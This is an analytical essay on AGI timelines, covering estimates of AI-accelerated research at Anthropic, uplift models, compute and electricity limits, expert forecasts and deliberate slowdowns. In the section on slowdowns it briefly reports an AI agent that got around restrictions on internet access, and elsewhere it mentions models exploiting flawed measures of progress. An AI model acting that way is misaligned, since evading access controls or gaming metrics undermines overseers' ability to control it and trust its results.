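In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

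Anthropic had been more cautious about its overall pace in its public August risk report, where it said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was over 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

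A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the threshold is crossed when Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two, automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed this threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

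Anthropic changed its position within days in November. On the 2nd, it said in papers for its planned stock-market listing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On the 9th, it said in its technical document for Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. It added that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. On the 10th, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

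Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. Relying on expectations also makes sense for a safety rule, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after researchers have done the work behind it. Anthropic admitted in its November filings that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. But the determination adds little independent support for METR's estimate, because METR saw much of the same internal data and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

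### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the work researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more, in three steps. She wrote the post independently of METR's report on Anthropic and did not see the redacted parts.

She starts from effective compute. Because this is a product, its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of its two parts, training compute and software. Let C be the old growth rate of training compute and S the old growth rate from software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and total progress doubles, software must grow x times as fast as before:

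C + xS = 2(C + S), so x = 2 + C/S

The value of x is 3 if compute and software contributed equally in the past, and 2.5 if software contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Labour is only one input to better algorithms, since researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics that multiplies inputs after raising each to a power:

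pace of software progress = constant × labour^w × experiment compute^(1 − w)

For simplicity, she gives the two inputs equal weight, so w is one half. If AI does not add to experiment compute, doubling the pace of software progress then takes 4 times the labour (2²), and tripling it takes 9 times (3²). Other weights change the answer considerably.

| Weight on labour (w) | Labour needed for 2× software progress | Labour needed for 3× |
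|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 4.8× |
| 0.5 | 4× | 9× |
| 0.3 | 10× | 39× |

The last step allows for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so a company has to keep increasing its research effort to maintain the new pace. If, for illustration, effort had to grow by 40% a year to sustain the old pace, it would have to grow by a factor of 1.4^2.5, or about 2.3, each year to sustain a pace 2.5 times as fast. If hiring and experiment compute continue to grow as before, AI has to supply the difference. With equal weights, the labour uplift (the factor by which AI raises the work that researchers get done) would have to rise from 2.5², or 6.25, to about 10 in six months. If sustaining the old pace had instead required effort to double every year, the uplift would have to reach about 18 in six months.

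Cotra estimates a speedup of about 10 times but calls the figure very uncertain. She compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because people in large teams have to coordinate and often wait for one another. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

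### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12 from the latest internal model, close to Cotra's estimate. According to The Indian Express, this was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. But the figure comes from informal Slack polls, and METR considered it very weak evidence. Infobae explains that staff put little effort into their answers and that a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

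Running Cotra's calculation backwards shows that the match proves little. The table assumes equal weights and equal past contributions from compute and software, and it leaves out diminishing returns.

| Labour uplift | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| 3× | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| 6× | 2.4× | 1.7× |
| 12× | 3.5× | 2.2× |

An uplift of 6 would at first be enough to produce the 1.7-fold speed-up that METR guesses is due to AI. Staff who report an uplift of 12 could therefore be overstating it by a factor of two without contradicting METR. But 12 could also be about right, because diminishing returns raise the labour needed over time.

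Other evidence points to a large uplift but doesn't establish a figure of 12. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line was as useful as before, every model he tried implied an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and AI may write longer code. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) reported that AI tools increased their speed by a median factor of 3 but the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

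In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticized its survey for the small sample, the coarse questions and the way they were framed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a true fourfold uplift would leave Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without AI. Redwood thought it very unlikely that the models of the time met that standard. If Redwood was right, staff overstated their uplift then and may still be doing so.

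### The AI Futures Project's six methods

In their 10 November update, Lifland and colleagues used six methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive if nobody substantially slows development.

| Method | What it projects | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing and judging research, improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
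| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing effect of each point on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Software that keeps improving itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated histories that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | Median of February 2027 |

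The research-taste method gives two dates, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its settings. It extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line and assumes no further acceleration from automation, so someone can expect SAR in 2027 without believing that automation will speed up progress further. The method's weakness is its starting point, because research taste is hard to measure. If today's models judge research less well than the method assumes, reaching SAR at the same rate of progress would take longer.

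The labour-uplift method extrapolates staff's reports of their uplift along an exponential curve. Lifland and colleagues think the curve may rise too slowly, partly because it leaves out automation's effect on the rate of progress, but also that the reports may be too optimistic. Consistent exaggeration would cause only a limited error. If staff always claimed four times their true uplift, SAR would arrive two doublings later than the method suggests.

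Projections from Anthropic's automation levels depend on the curve chosen. A straight line through the two figures for work that Claude "led" (about 1% in February and 26% in August) reaches 90% around the end of 2027. If the odds of Claude leading a task instead keep growing at the same rate, which produces an S-shaped curve, the share reaches 90% in February 2027. Todd, whom Zvi quotes, projects a date between these, with Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to full automation by the end of the year. None of these projections shows how long the last tasks will take, and supervised work still requires people.

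Each extra ECI point now seems to multiply the uplift by more than it used to, and the fourth method assumes that this effect will keep growing linearly. If the staff's reports are accurate, the forecast is December 2027. If AI instead provided no meaningful automation a year ago, the forecast moves earlier, to July, because all of today's speed-up must have appeared within a year.

Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year, assuming that better software alone can drive runaway progress. That assumption is the point in dispute, so the model provides no evidence that runaway progress will happen.

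The last method uses the group's full model, which simulates many possible histories with different settings. Lifland and colleagues kept only the histories in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In half of those, SAR arrives by February 2027. This is earlier than the research-taste method's date because the full model includes further automation and because most of the remaining histories start with better AI judgement. In the median remaining history, AI already matched the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026.

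That starting point is doubtful. In June, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude could match skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still had large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. METR's later tests of judgement suggest the same. Davidson also notes that the speed-up might come from better coding than expected. If so, an AI with modest research taste could produce the 1.7-fold speed-up, and the histories the filter kept would overstate how close SAR is.

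The histories that passed the filter were also unusual, because the model had given such a large speed-up a very low probability. Keeping only the matching histories is a sound way to use new evidence if the model is roughly right, but if the model is wrong, they may match November's figure for the wrong reasons. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the model gave later dates for SAR, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the histories first kept. This suggests that February 2027 is too early even on the group's own assumptions.

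Five of the six methods give dates in 2027, but these forecasts aren't independent because they use overlapping data from one company. If Anthropic's index exaggerates its recent progress, several of the dates will be too early.

### Shorter timelines and an intelligence explosion

Davidson separates two conclusions people draw from METR's report. The first is that AI will soon fully automate AI research, which means shorter timelines. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, a process many call an intelligence explosion. He became much more confident in the first conclusion and moderately more confident in the second.

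His reasons follow the three stages of the loop. Research labour seems to have risen quickly while AECI rose by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress, so he now thinks better models add much more labour than he had assumed. This raises the value of *a* in the simple model above.

He changed his mind less about the second stage. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth also accelerates. But Davidson finds it more plausible that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace, and a doubling doesn't test that view. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers might not find them while compute stays fixed. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the work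 and it isn't confident.

At the third stage, research effort seems to produce slightly more progress than he had thought, because some of the late-2025 acceleration probably had causes other than AI. Anyone who accepts that progress doubled but doubts that AI caused it has to believe that research effort produces more progress than expected, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up significantly. Getting more progress from the same effort also makes an explosion more likely.

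In September, Cunningham and colleagues had found that the loop of AI speeding up AI research was not yet self-sustaining. METR's report doesn't refute this, because Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout the period and we can't tell from its faster progress what would have happened with fixed compute. Davidson, writing after METR's report, thinks the question is still open and is less convinced of an explosion than Lifland and colleagues.

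The first conclusion matters more for an AGI forecast. Davidson points out that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if the loop never sustains itself. AGI could arrive during that period of faster progress. An intelligence explosion would mainly shorten the time between automated AI research and AI that outperforms people at everything else.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

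Evidence published after METR's report only partly resolves the other doubts. The first doubt is that the report covers only one company. METR's figure for all developers is 1.4, well below its figure for Anthropic. Its November time-horizon results also show no clear acceleration across the field. The doubling time was no shorter than in METR's January estimate, although METR had changed its tasks in between.

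Zvi's *AI #196* reports that in late November OpenAI released its own figures on how the perplexity of its models has improved during pretraining, the stage at which they learn to predict text. (Lower perplexity means better predictions.) OpenAI also asked other companies to do the same. Their figures could show whether progress is accelerating elsewhere, but perplexity covers only one stage of training and can't show how much of any improvement came from AI doing research.

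The second doubt is whether faster progress on well-specified tasks carries over to other work. Anthropic's index, AECI, favours tasks that are easy to verify, and the company's models are getting close to the top of many of the benchmarks it uses. METR also found signs that AECI understates progress, since it has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. In the OpenAI data that Naam analysed, reliability on real research tasks improved slowly, which gives some reason to think AECI overstates the gain in useful work.

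The hardest problem is still that outsiders can't see some of the evidence. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, which would help most if it included the data that METR had to leave out. Without that data, outsiders can test the assumptions that link a 1.7-fold speed-up to a date for SAR, but they have to take METR's word for much of the case that AI caused the speed-up.

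### Adding the loop to an extrapolation

A forecaster can account for AI speeding up AI research by changing how long each future doubling takes. Suppose the time horizon must double eight more times and the next doubling would take four months at the current pace.

| Assumption | Months until the target |
|---|---|
| Every doubling takes four months | 32 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 23 |
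| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the one before | 46 |
| The pace doubles immediately and stays there | 16 |

The second row represents a loop that accelerates, and the third a loop in which diminishing returns slow progress. The last row applies METR's estimate directly, which is justified only if the four-month figure comes from before the speed-up. METR measured Anthropic's acceleration against the period from March 2024 to October 2025. A trend fitted to models from late 2026 already includes whatever AI has contributed so far, so halving its doubling time would count that contribution twice.

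## Allowing for limits on inputs, missing abilities and deliberate slowdowns

Doubling times can also get longer. AI companies have kept up the recent pace by buying many more chips and hiring many more researchers every year, and they can't do either at the same rate forever.

### Chips, electricity and researchers

Todd estimates that the computing power available for training and running AI triples every year, because spending on AI chips roughly doubles and each dollar buys about 1.6 times as much computing as the year before. He expects this growth to continue until at least 2028 and then run into limits.

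| Input | Recent growth | Where growth may run out |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI chips | Spending doubles each year | AI already uses about half of the most advanced production capacity |
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | Not the main limit so far | Enough for perhaps 20% more chips a year from 2029 |
| Electricity | On course for 4% or more of US supply by 2028 | A further tenfold rise by 2030 would take 40% or more |
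| Researchers | OpenAI's staff grew from about 300 in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025 | Too few qualified people from the early 2030s |

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. Its output for AI has grown much faster than its total output because AI has taken over capacity that used to serve mobile phones. After one more doubling, little would be left to take over, and growth would depend on how fast TSMC can build factories. Those factories need lithography machines that only one company, ASML, makes. Todd thinks it possible that ASML, even at full stretch, could support only 20% more chips a year from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, computing power grows by a factor of:

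1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56

That is an increase of 56% a year, compared with a threefold increase each year now. At the slower rate, a ninefold increase would take 4.9 years (ln 9 / ln 1.56) instead of two.

Todd himself estimates that two years' progress would take three to five years. The lower figure makes sense if algorithms keep improving at today's rate, which cuts the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Effective compute would then grow 4.7-fold a year instead of ninefold, and two years' progress would take just under three years. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress as well. If growth in the research workforce also slows dramatically, Todd expects two years' progress to take five to seven years.

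The 30% growth rate in this calculation has better support than the 20%. It matches an Epoch AI estimate, which Todd cites, of how fast chips' processing power has improved. He credits better adaptation of chips to AI with roughly another 30% a year in the past, but leaves it out of his calculation for the years after 2029. Including it would give 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.3, so computing power would still double every year. Leaving it out is defensible, since much of that gain came from switching to simpler number formats, which chip designers can't keep doing. The 20% comes from interview remarks by the head of a chip-analysis firm, though a forecast by the AI Futures Project is in line with it. Todd adds that a simple Epoch model of delays in building also points to compute growth slowing gradually, which supports a slowdown but not that exact figure.

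The slowdown would also be less sudden than the calculation suggests. The 56% is growth in yearly production, but developers can keep using the chips they already have. Suppose production has been tripling each year and then grows by only 56% a year. If no chips wear out, the total in use still doubles in the first year, then grows by 80% in the second and 69% in the third.

Estimates of AI's electricity use vary by more than a factor of two. The research organisation RAND put it at 117 gigawatts, or 8.4% of US supply, by 2028, while Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and SemiAnalysis gave figures between 3.5% and 5%. Companies could get more electricity by paying two or three times the usual price, which they could afford because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI. More money could also increase chip production, since TSMC has invested only $150 billion over the past five years and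 AI companies may eventually earn trillions. But new power plants and factories take years to build, whatever the budget.

AI may ease the shortage of researchers by doing some of their work. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR found a hiring spree might have started Anthropic's acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

### AGI by 2030, or a slowdown

Todd concludes from these limits that AI will probably either reach AGI by around 2030 or improve much more slowly afterwards. AGI would then be more likely to arrive in the next few years than in the years that follow. The table illustrates this with invented annual hazards, which stay at 12% in one column and drop to 4% after five years in the other.

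| Years from now | 12% every year | 12% for five years, then 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 72% | 57% |
| 15 | 85% | 65% |

The last figure is 1 − 0.88^5 × 0.96^10. The median moves only from the sixth year to the seventh, so two forecasters can give almost the same median and still disagree widely about the chance of a long wait. A falling hazard also makes the median more sensitive to small changes in the early hazard. If the hazard in the first five years is 10% instead of 12%, the median in the last column moves from the seventh year to the tenth.

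Whether the hazard should fall that far depends on algorithmic progress. One of Davidson's priors gives every 1% increase in compute an equal chance of producing AGI, before any adjustment for past failures. On that assumption, slowing compute growth from threefold a year to 56% a year cuts a 12% hazard to about 5%. If better algorithms count in the same way and keep improving at their present pace, the hazard falls only to between 8% and 9%, and the chance of AGI within 15 years is nearly 80%. The argument that AGI must arrive either soon or much later therefore holds only if algorithmic progress slows too.

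Even at the slower rate of 56% a year, computing power grows about 85-fold in a decade, as much as it now grows in four years. If AGI needs the equivalent of four more years of today's growth after 2029, it would arrive in the late 2030s.

LEAP's panelists seem to have expected a slowdown much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert in the spring survey did not expect an 80% time horizon of eight hours until 2030, only 1.2 doublings above the 3.4 hours forecast for the end of 2026. The two forecasts are medians from separate questions, but if Todd is right that the inputs will keep growing until 2028, shortages of chips or staff can hardly explain such a sudden slowdown. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, and the public in 2037. If the horizon of about a work week that The Information reported in November is a 50% horizon, and the ratio between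 50% and 80% horizons has not changed, the 80% horizon would be nearly eight hours, so AI may already have nearly reached the experts' 2030 milestone.

### Work that nobody can easily check

More compute would help less if current training methods can't teach some of the abilities that AGI requires. Todd thinks the best argument for this is that reinforcement learning works best when answers can be checked, so AI could become superhuman at mathematics and much of coding but remain poor at tasks that have vague goals, need a lot of background knowledge or last for months. Most office jobs involve a lot of that work.

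If AI makes a share s of a job k times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

A programmer who spends half the week coding, and does it ten times faster with AI, gets only 1.8 times as much done. Even instant coding would only double the programmer's output, and people would still set the pace of the economy and of science.

Models seem to have moved far ahead on work that is easy to check. In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt tentatively put their 50% horizon on easy-to-verify software tasks at between a month and several years as of March 2026, though he thought the 90% horizon was much lower. Naam, by contrast, gets 80% horizons of minutes from the work of OpenAI's and Google's staff. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) calls the nature of this gap one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. In one of the tests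 that try to measure it, AI managers run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

Todd answers that skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other work. OpenAI's o1 improved at legal reasoning, for example, although OpenAI doesn't seem to have trained it specifically for that. AI can also grade answers that can't be checked against a simple key, because judging an answer, such as a business strategy, is easier than coming up with one. And small gains in reliability can make a large difference to long tasks. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing a 20-step task from 12% to 82%.

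The reliability argument is the strongest of these, but it assumes that errors at each step are independent and that nobody corrects them. It also implies a sudden improvement that OpenAI's data on real research tasks don't yet show, at least at 80% success. The evidence on carry-over is harder to judge because people disagree about how good AI has become at tasks without an answer key. Todd cites a New York Times finding from March 2026 that most people preferred AI's writing to that of famous authors, including Cormac McCarthy. But Zvi's *AI #196*, from November, describes AI as still remarkably bad at writing.

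### Erdil, Patel and LeCun

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote one of the best-known arguments that AGI will take decades. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast discussion with Kokotajlo, Erdil gives 2040 as his current median for full automation. He sees a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years, meaning that AI keeps improving itself by many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%.

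METR's report on Anthropic is some evidence against Erdil, but a doubled pace is far short of many orders of magnitude. Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear soon after AI automates AI research. His reply works only if AI can automate that research while it still has those weaknesses.

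Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, has changed his mind on this point. In June 2025, Patel (2025) argued that large companies were holding back from AI because models lacked basic abilities, above all the ability to keep learning on the job, rather than because managers were stodgy. He had reached this conclusion after spending over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that companies were training models separately to use web browsers and spreadsheets, which he argued would be pointless if AI were close to learning as people do.

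In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months. Earlier in the year he would have guessed most of a decade. By 13 November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030. Progress in mathematics changed his mind most. AI was unreliable at addition in 2023, but has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI proves theorems but shows little sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI research needs those skills less, because AI companies mainly want methods that measurably work, while mathematicians want to understand their subject. He says AI can find such methods by persistently trying many known ideas.

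Patel (2026) hasn't withdrawn his earlier criticism. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still considers AI worse than people at almost everything, and remarks that a model able to solve Millennium Prize problems can't edit his videos. But he claims that AI research can advance without the missing abilities and then provide them.

One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work, because models learn to exploit flawed measures. Patel answered that researchers already have good ones, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he paid for, which found that better data accounted for more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs did. Most of the data improvements came from filtering text and generating synthetic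 text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

Patel's reply is sound for pretraining, but the comparison with mathematics is weaker than he suggests. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation and near certainty. A new training method may need an expensive run before anyone knows whether it works, and a gain on a small model may disappear on a large one. METR's recent finding that models could not design useful tests of AI systems also supports Wu. Patel has made a reasonable case that the missing abilities matter less for AI research than for most jobs, but he has not shown that AI research can do without them.

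Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects more to large language models as a route to human-level AI than to predictions that it will arrive soon. In 2022 he predicted that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it. Todd recounts that GPT-3.5 could answer that question fairly consistently within months, and that GPT-4 answered it easily. That refutes the specific prediction, though describing what happens to an object is easier than handling one. In 2025 LeCun said human-level AI might take "several years", not decades. The French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still did not consider large language models a viable path to human-level AI. These views are compatible, so his scepticism about today's models isn't by itself a forecast of late AGI.

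### What panelists and researchers think is missing

The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists in spring 2026 which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary of the survey does not give their answers. Panelists' written reasons from earlier surveys show some of their disagreements. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some attributed the rush to build data centres to a financial bubble, while others expected better AI agents to raise companies' revenue dramatically without more staff. If the first group is right, funding could run out before the supply of chips does.

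On an earlier question, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. Panelists with high forecasts often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to a solution. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed such statements. If the proof that Patel describes holds up, AI did this about 14 years before 2040. This is a good reason to doubt confident claims about what AI can't do in fields with checkable answers, but we can infer little from it about management or teaching.

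Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a survey that the news site Cybernews ran online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% said current methods might be enough and 19.4% said they were enough. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points on the 52.4%.

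Needing a breakthrough doesn't imply a long wait. In the same survey, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, which adds up to 66%. Since 52.4% said AGI needs a breakthrough, at least 18% of respondents must have said this and also chosen one of those early answers.

If AGI requires another breakthrough, forecasters can estimate the chance of one from how often breakthroughs have occurred. Todd says that advances as fundamental as deep learning or the transformer (the design behind today's language models) have occurred roughly once a decade. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − e^(−n/10), which is 33% over four years and 63% over ten. The chance of the breakthrough AGI needs is lower, since a major advance might not solve the problem holding AGI back. More researchers and AI assistance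 could raise the rate of breakthroughs.

### Deliberate slowdowns

Many of the shortest forecasts, including Lifland and colleagues' November dates, assume that nobody slows AI down. Zvi (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year, "absent any slowing down". Christiano and Kokotajlo both want a slowdown, so they hope this condition will not hold. Zvi also notes that these timelines would lengthen if companies or governments paced or paused AI development.

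OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, but by late November it had released new versions of Astra and Sol. Pauses this short can't delay AGI by more than a few months.

The earlier invented curve, with a median in 2033, can illustrate the effect of a longer slowdown. In this example, there is a 30% chance that governments stop all progress for two years from the start of 2028, after which it resumes where it left off.

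| By the end of | No slowdown | Two-year pause | Overall (70/30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 14% | 6% | 12% |
| 2030 | 32% | 14% | 27% |
| 2033 | 53% | 40% | 49% |

A two-year pause matters for a 2030 forecast but lowers the overall figure for 2033 by only four points. Even that reduction may be too large, because chip factories could keep working during a pause, so developers would resume with far more computing power.

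This calculation treats the chance of a slowdown as unrelated to how close AGI is, but people are more likely to intervene if AI is advancing fast. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI is on a fast path, with a 70% chance of AGI by 2030 if nobody intervenes, and a 60% chance that it is on a slow path, with a 7% chance. A forecaster who imagines a world without intervention gets 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 7%, or 32%. Suppose also that governments would prevent AGI before 2030 in half of the fast cases but only a sixth of the slow ones, which makes 30% overall. Multiplying 32% by the 70% chance of no intervention gives 23%. The correct figure is lower:

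0.4 × 1/2 × 70% + 0.6 × 5/6 × 7% = 17.5%

The difference arises because governments intervene most often when AGI is nearest. The cases without intervention are therefore mostly those where AI was slow anyway, and AGI arrives by 2030 in only 25% of them, not 32%. A published "no slowdown" forecast usually describes what would happen if nobody intervened, so multiplying it by the chance of no slowdown tends to overstate the overall probability.

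There is little data on how likely a long slowdown is. In the Cybernews survey, 39.2% of researchers wanted slower development of the most advanced AI and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, but researchers don't make that decision. Christiano worries about slowing down while AI companies' security is weak, because others could steal the most powerful systems or the methods for building them. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

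The condition also rules out only deliberate slowdowns. In February 2025, Metaculus gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030. Todd thinks an invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and halt the supply of AI chips. He expects AI to keep improving for a while on chips already installed, and new factories in the United States to restore supply within a couple of years. A forecast that assumes only "no deliberate slowdown" should already include this risk and the risk of a recession, so lowering the forecast to account for them would count them twice.

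## Reading published estimates of 40 to 50 percent

Forecasters usually compare their own estimates with published ones, many of which lie between 40 and 50 percent. Articles often list these together as if they supported one another, but whether they do depends on which event each estimate covers and by what date.

### Estimates for 2028 and 2029

At the end of 2011, Shane Legg published a forecast on his blog that gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2028. He repeated it in October 2023, adding that he would not be surprised if human-level AI had not arrived by then, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says he was still "comfortable" with 50% for minimal AGI in September 2026. By the end of November he had raised the figure to 65%, according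 to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

The percentage stayed the same for almost 15 years, but the claim became much bolder as 2028 approached. The last column gives the constant annual hazard that would produce each figure by the end of 2028.

| When stated | Chance by 2028 | Years left | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2011 | 50% | 17 | 4% |
| October 2023 | 50% | 5.2 | 13% |
| September 2026 | 50% | 2.3 | 26% |
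| November 2026 | 65% | 2.1 | 39% |

In September 2026, a forecaster who still assumed a 4% chance each year would have given AGI only a 9% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. To reach 50%, Legg needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10, unless he had always expected the probability to be concentrated in the late 2020s. He may also have been forecasting an easier event by then, since minimal AGI requires less than some readings of "human-level".

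Inc. Russia's report of Legg's latest figure, 65%, leaves out the word "minimal" and gives the date as "до 2028 года", which usually means before 2028 begins. The English "by 2028" may include the whole year. If Legg meant the earlier deadline, 65% would require a hazard of just over 60% a year. Inc. Russia doesn't quote him, so it is safer to assume that he is still forecasting minimal AGI by 2028.

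Going from 50% to 65% implies a likelihood ratio of 1.9. Inc. Russia links the change to a run of scientific results, above all a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. A mathematician at Anthropic produced the proof with Claude, and it passed the main independent technical checks, though the institute that offers the prize had not yet accepted it. The proof is strong evidence of what AI can do at its best, but it shows little about whether AI still fails at things most people can do, which is Legg's test for minimal AGI.

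Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, gives dates without probabilities. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that in October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year. 80,000 Hours, Marcus and Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) record earlier statements that make this look less like a steady trend.

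| When stated | What Hassabis said | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

His latest dates are close to those he gave in January 2025, so most of the change during 2026 reversed an earlier shift.

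In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) contrasts the optimistic statement from the spring with one from January 2026, when Hassabis was still saying five to ten years. Hassabis's January definition of AGI required physical skill and everything human minds can do, including inventing a theory comparable to general relativity. Marcus shares that definition and expects no AGI this decade. In October, Hassabis still required the full cognitive range of the human brain, but Mint's account doesn't mention physical skill, so he may have been forecasting a somewhat easier event.

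"Two to three years" is also hard to compare with a 50% estimate because Hassabis doesn't say how sure he is. The chance he leaves for AGI taking more than three years would be 25% if the range covers the middle half of his distribution, but only 5% if it covers the middle 90%. Tom's Guide also reports that he acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AI more seriously, which is another reason not to treat the range as very precise.

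Legg and Hassabis give similar dates for AGI but mean different things by it. Legg seems to expect minimal AGI around 2028. According to The Decoder, he expects full AGI three to six years later, which would be 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. Hassabis expects something close to full AGI by 2029.

### Estimates for the early 2030s

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours gave a 40% chance to a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years, whether or not people would call it AGI. He gave 30% to a medium scenario, in which this happens before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a wait of decades. All three figures assume no major pause. The first two add up to a 70% chance of transformative effects before 2036, which is consistent with his separate statement that AGI by 2035 is more likely than not.

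Todd warns that his figures can easily move by 25 percentage points "depending on the day", so quoting only his 40% for the fast scenario makes him sound much surer than he is. A shift of that size in either direction would put the estimate anywhere from 15% to 65%, a tenfold range in odds.

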